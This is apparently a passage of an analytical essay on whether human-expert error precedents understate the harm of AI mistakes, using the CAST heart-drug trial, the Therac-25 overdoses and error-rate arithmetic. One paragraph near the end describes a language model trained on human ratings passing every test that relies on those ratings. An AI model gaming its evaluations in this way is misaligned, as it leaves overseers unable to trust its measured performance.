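In most of the cases, AI systems fail more often on items that people find hard, but also fail on some that people find easy. The clearest exceptions are altered images and Go, where researchers searched for inputs that only the machine would get wrong. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) proposes a "crocodile conjecture" that no tiny change to a photograph of bananas could make people see a crocodile. People misread blurry pictures and visual illusions, but the paper does not count those as adversarial inputs.

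The cases differ most on recognition. A Go player can see the threatened ring, but a reader often can't tell that a chatbot's answer is false. Foresight is the least studied of the four, and half of the cases have no measurement of it.

Human-like errors on scans or silhouettes are weak evidence that a system will err like a person on other tasks. Athreya and Malladi also tested their 45 models on three tasks besides silhouettes, such as picking the odd colour out of three. The models that seemed most human-like on one task were often not the most human-like on another (rank correlations of 0.15 to 0.62).

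### The argument

The argument that human-expert precedents understate the risk of AI accidents goes like this:

1. In the precedents, other people could recognise and correct the experts' errors, so the recorded harm is what remained after correction.
2. AI errors are harder for people to foresee or recognise.
3. Fewer AI errors will therefore be corrected, and the average error will do more harm than the precedents suggest.

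Schneier and Sanders point out that people sometimes make incomprehensible mistakes, but rarely, and that others tend to keep people who behave this way out of decision-making positions. The experts in the precedents have therefore passed a filter that an AI system with excellent average scores might bypass. Schneier and Sanders recommend confining AI systems to decisions that suit their actual abilities.

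The conclusion is about harm per error. It could be true even if AI caused less harm in total, because an AI system might make far fewer errors.

### Heart drugs that raised deaths

An error can also go unrecognised even when thousands of experts make it. In the 1980s, doctors widely prescribed drugs to suppress the extra heartbeats that are common after a heart attack. Survivors with many of these beats are more likely to die suddenly, and the beats can develop into a fatal rhythm disturbance, so doctors expected that suppressing them would save lives. The drugs did suppress the beats, as doctors could confirm by recording a patient's heartbeat.

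Earlier studies had been too small to show whether the drugs also helped patients live longer, according to Wiki Journal Club. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987, was large enough. Its researchers first gave the drugs to 2,309 patients, and the extra beats subsided in 1,727 of them, as the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) describes. They then randomly assigned those patients to a drug or a placebo, so the trial compared only patients for whom the treatment appeared to work.

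In April 1989 the trial's safety board reviewed the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. It found "to its surprise", according to Maloney (1989), in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, that 56 of 730 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo. The researchers stopped that part of the trial. The final results, from *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), cover an average of ten months per patient:

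| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from disturbed heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other deaths from heart disease | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs caused about one extra death for every 21 patients, which no doctor could have detected from their own practice. At the trial's death rates, a doctor with 20 such patients would have a 49% chance of seeing at most one death in ten months if they prescribed the drugs, and a 15% chance of seeing two or more if they didn't. A study would need about 370 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference this large.

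Doctors also couldn't tell from the way patients died that the drugs were responsible, because heart attack survivors sometimes die suddenly without any drug, and the treatment was meant to prevent such deaths. Fainting, further heart attacks and other non-fatal events were about equally common in both groups, so there were no milder warning signs.

Doctors' experience even seemed to favour the drugs. In Sensible Medicine's *Most Important*, David Rind recalls training at a hospital that tried one drug after another to find one that suppressed a patient's abnormal rhythm. Patients for whom this worked lived longer than the others. As a junior doctor, Rind asked his seniors whether those patients might have lived longer even without the drug. Data from the CAST trials later supported his suspicion. After adjustment for other differences, patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress had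 about a third less risk of death or cardiac arrest from a disturbed rhythm.

Rind's account also shows that a doctor could suspect the drug in a single case. In July 1988, a 35-year-old man on Rind's ward died the night after he was prescribed encainide, and Rind told the family the drug was the most likely cause. Doctors knew that these drugs sometimes made heart rhythms worse, but they could not tell from individual deaths whether the drugs killed more people than they saved.

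The harm didn't show up in national statistics either, even though the manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking the two drugs. In *Impact of the food and drug administration approval of flecainide and encainide*, Anderson, Pratt and colleagues (1997) found that the death rate from coronary artery disease fell steadily throughout the 1980s, including while the drugs were popular. They rejected claims of 6,000 to 25,000 extra deaths a year. But sales of the wider class of drugs didn't grow, so many patients had probably switched from older drugs, whose effect on survival was also untested. If the older drugs were just as harmful, the switch would not have changed the death rate.

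The episode was only partly an honest mistake. Leefmann (2021), in *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, accepts for the sake of argument a history by the philosopher Bennett Holman. In Holman's account, experts disagreed from the start. Bernard Lown, a leading proponent of the theory behind the drugs, warned that only a minority of patients needed their extra beats suppressed. A conference organised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the drug companies nevertheless decided that suppressing the beats was enough for approval, without evidence of improved survival. The cardiologist who led its expert panel had industry support and cut off critical discussion. The companies then marketed the drugs heavily. Some experts had foreseen the problem, but most practising doctors heard little of their doubts.

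CAST therefore weakens the premise that other people could recognise the experts' errors. Colleagues are good at noticing when someone departs from accepted practice, but when the accepted practice does harm, they are likely to be making the same mistake. Only a randomised trial exposed this mistake, and researchers can run such trials on AI too, as they did with breast-screening software in Sweden. Harm that nobody has recognised can't become a precedent, so lists of precedents probably understate the harm done by people as well.

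### Strange errors and unnoticed errors

The premise that AI errors are harder "to foresee or recognise" combines two claims. Alien errors are hard to foresee, at least until people learn about them, but they are not necessarily hard to notice. An error can be human-like or alien, and in either case people may notice it or miss it:

| | People usually notice | People often miss |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like | A typing slip that stops a program from running | A heart drug that corrects the rhythm and raises deaths |
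| Alien | Advice to add glue to pizza | A citation of a court case that doesn't exist |

Schneier and Sanders show how weird AI mistakes are with examples of chatbots recommending eating rocks and putting glue on pizza. The strangeness of these errors makes them less dangerous, because hardly anyone would follow the advice and rejecting it takes no special knowledge. Among errors that reach a reader, plausible ones are more likely to do harm.

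How strange an error looks also depends on how much of it the reader sees. An agent's final report may look fine, just as a citation of an invented court case may, even though the agent's log contains reasoning nobody would accept.

Asking a model to explain its answer may not reveal a mistake, because the explanation can be plausible even when the answer is wrong. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) had 19 models judge whether portraits were real photographs or AI-made versions of the same people. The models gave the kinds of reasons people give, but those reasons matched the model's verdict whether or not it was right. Their stated confidence was also a poor guide to whether they were right.

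This raises a problem for Schneier and Sanders's suggestion that developers penalise unintelligible mistakes more heavily than intelligible ones. The remaining mistakes would be easier to understand and perhaps to predict, but might also be easier to overlook. This could be worthwhile where experts who know the usual human errors review every answer. It looks worse for members of the public, who may notice a mistake only if the answer sounds absurd.

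An error also has to be recognized in time to prevent harm, and in the Cruise crash it was recognized too late. An absurd error in a draft does little damage because an editor can delete it, but the same error in a system that acts without waiting for approval may cause harm before anyone reads the log.

### Error rate and uncaught harm

Suppose that AI errors really are harder to catch. Whether AI then does more harm than people depends on how often each goes wrong:

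uncaught errors per use = error rate × share of errors that checks miss

The figures in this table are purely illustrative.

| | Error rate | Share missed | Uncaught errors per 1,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5% | 0.2 | 10 |
| AI | 2% | 0.7 | 14 |
| AI, improved | 1.43% | 0.7 | 10 |
| AI, improved further | 1% | 0.7 | 7 |
| AI with no working checks | 1% | 1 | 10 |

With an error rate of 2%, the AI makes less than half as many errors as people, but 40% more errors go uncaught. Because 70% of its errors go uncaught, its error rate would have to fall below about 1.43% for its rate of uncaught errors to drop below people's 1%. Even then, each AI error would be 3.5 times as likely as a human one to go uncaught. So the argument can be right about harm per error even when replacing people with AI would reduce total harm.

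A system can't let through more errors than it makes. If people let through errors in 1% of cases, an AI system with an error rate below 1% will let through fewer, even if its errors are so alien that nobody catches any of them. This comparison assumes that the errors are equally serious.

To include the seriousness of errors and the number of uses, the formula becomes:

expected harm = number of uses × error rate × share missed × average harm per uncaught error

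If an uncaught AI error does twice as much damage as a human one, the AI's error rate has to fall below about 0.71% instead of 1.43%. AI errors could be more damaging if people's errors usually stay within the limits of common sense and an AI system's sometimes don't. The opposite is also possible, since people sometimes make very damaging errors.

AI is also cheap enough that organisations may use it to handle far more cases than their staff did. If staff used to handle 10,000 cases a year and an AI system with a 1% error rate handles 30,000, uncaught errors rise from 100 to 210, even though the share of cases with an uncaught error falls from 1% to 0.7%. The system may still be worth using if nobody handled the other 20,000 cases before, because the people involved may be better off with a service that is occasionally wrong than with none.

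Both the error rate and the share of errors that go unnoticed can change. Error rates have fallen quickly in some areas. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) found that newer models made fewer errors of every type when describing pictures. The only type that remained significant was relying on different parts of the picture than people do, which a reader who sees only the description might not notice.

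As errors become rarer, however, people may check less carefully. If the AI's error rate falls from 2% to 1.5% but the share of errors that people miss rises from 70% to 95%, uncaught errors stay at about 14 per 1,000 outputs. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, can also raise the share missed, as it probably did among the radiologists who read mammograms with software. A checker who works independently can lower that share, because people more easily catch errors they would not make themselves, as when two people read the same scan.

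I know of no profession in which researchers have measured both the error rate and the share of errors missed, for people and for AI, in the same work.

The formula gives an average, so it doesn't show how errors cluster when many people rely on copies of one model. An insurer, a regulator or a hospital might accept a slightly higher average to avoid a small chance of the same mistake happening everywhere at once.

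### Testing and repair

One reply to the argument is that developers can test AI on a scale that would be impossible with people. If a system passes *n* independent tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 300 tests the limit is 1%, and after 3 million, more than any doctor or accountant could take, it is one in a million.

But the calculation assumes that the test cases resemble those the system will encounter in use. KataGo's practice games rarely contained the rings that defeated it, and some of Cruise's employees thought a crash like the one in San Francisco was unrealistic. Testers can also search automatically for failures, as the Go researchers did, but they still have to decide where to search and what counts as a failure.

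Tests can also measure the wrong thing. Hägele and colleagues divide a model's consistent error into two parts: the model's failure to meet its training objective, and the difference between that objective and what its designers wanted. They worry that, if the objective is badly specified, the second part will come to dominate as models become more capable.

CAST is a human example of this second kind of error. Encainide and flecainide suppressed extra heartbeats, which was what companies had to show for approval. More tests of that effect would only have strengthened doctors' confidence in the drugs. Similarly, a language model trained to give answers that people rate highly could pass every test if the tests also relied on people's ratings.

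The other reply is that developers can repair every copy of a system at once, as they do with driverless cars. But a profession can also change quickly. Newspapers and television reported the CAST results in April 1989. The government had not told doctors first because, Maloney explains, it believed that doing so would have taken several months and possibly cost lives. Sales of the two drugs and others of their type then fell by 75%, according to Anderson and colleagues.

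Doctors may also have learned too broad a lesson. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that they began avoiding flecainide in patients with kinds of heart disease that the trial had not studied. Repairs to AI systems can fall short too, as they did with KataGo and Waymo's cars. Tseng and colleagues conclude from the attempts to repair KataGo that developers need more varied training and defences that generalise from fewer examples.

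Repair also depends on someone noticing the fault. Flecainide was on the market for about three years before the trial exposed the danger. If a fault in an AI system went unnoticed for that long, being able to update every copy overnight would not help during that time.

### Software accidents as precedents

Accidents with ordinary software and automation may be better precedents for AI. Like AI failures, they involve identical copies, unusual inputs and operators who trust a machine that is nearly always right. For example, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, several of them fatal.

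Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner investigated the Therac-25 accidents in 1993. In two of them, at a hospital in Texas, the operator had entered the wrong type of treatment and then quickly corrected it. The screen showed the correction, but a programming error let the machine fire a powerful beam without the equipment that should have been in its path. Earlier machines had physical safeguards against this, whereas the Therac-25 relied more on software. After the first Texas accident, the manufacturer told the hospital that an overdose was impossible. The hospital's physicist and the operator eventually worked out how to reproduce the fault.

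This was an alien error by the definition used here. No competent technician would give a patient a massive overdose because a colleague had corrected a form too quickly. The error was also hard to recognise, because the screen displayed the right treatment. Someone working from a list of errors made by well-meaning doctors would not have thought of it.

Software accidents are imperfect precedents too, because they might understate how hard AI errors are to find and fix. Programmers could find the Therac-25's fault in its code and correct it, but they usually can't do this with a neural network, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of learned numbers. Ordinary programs also do a narrow range of tasks, while the same language model can give medical advice and run commands on a company's computers.

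Famous accidents of either kind also can't show how often errors happen, because people remember them for their harm and rarely count the uses that went well. They are more useful for designing safeguards. A physical lock that blocks a radiation beam unless the right equipment is in place protects patients from programming errors that nobody has found yet. A company can similarly withhold the permissions an AI agent would need to do serious damage.
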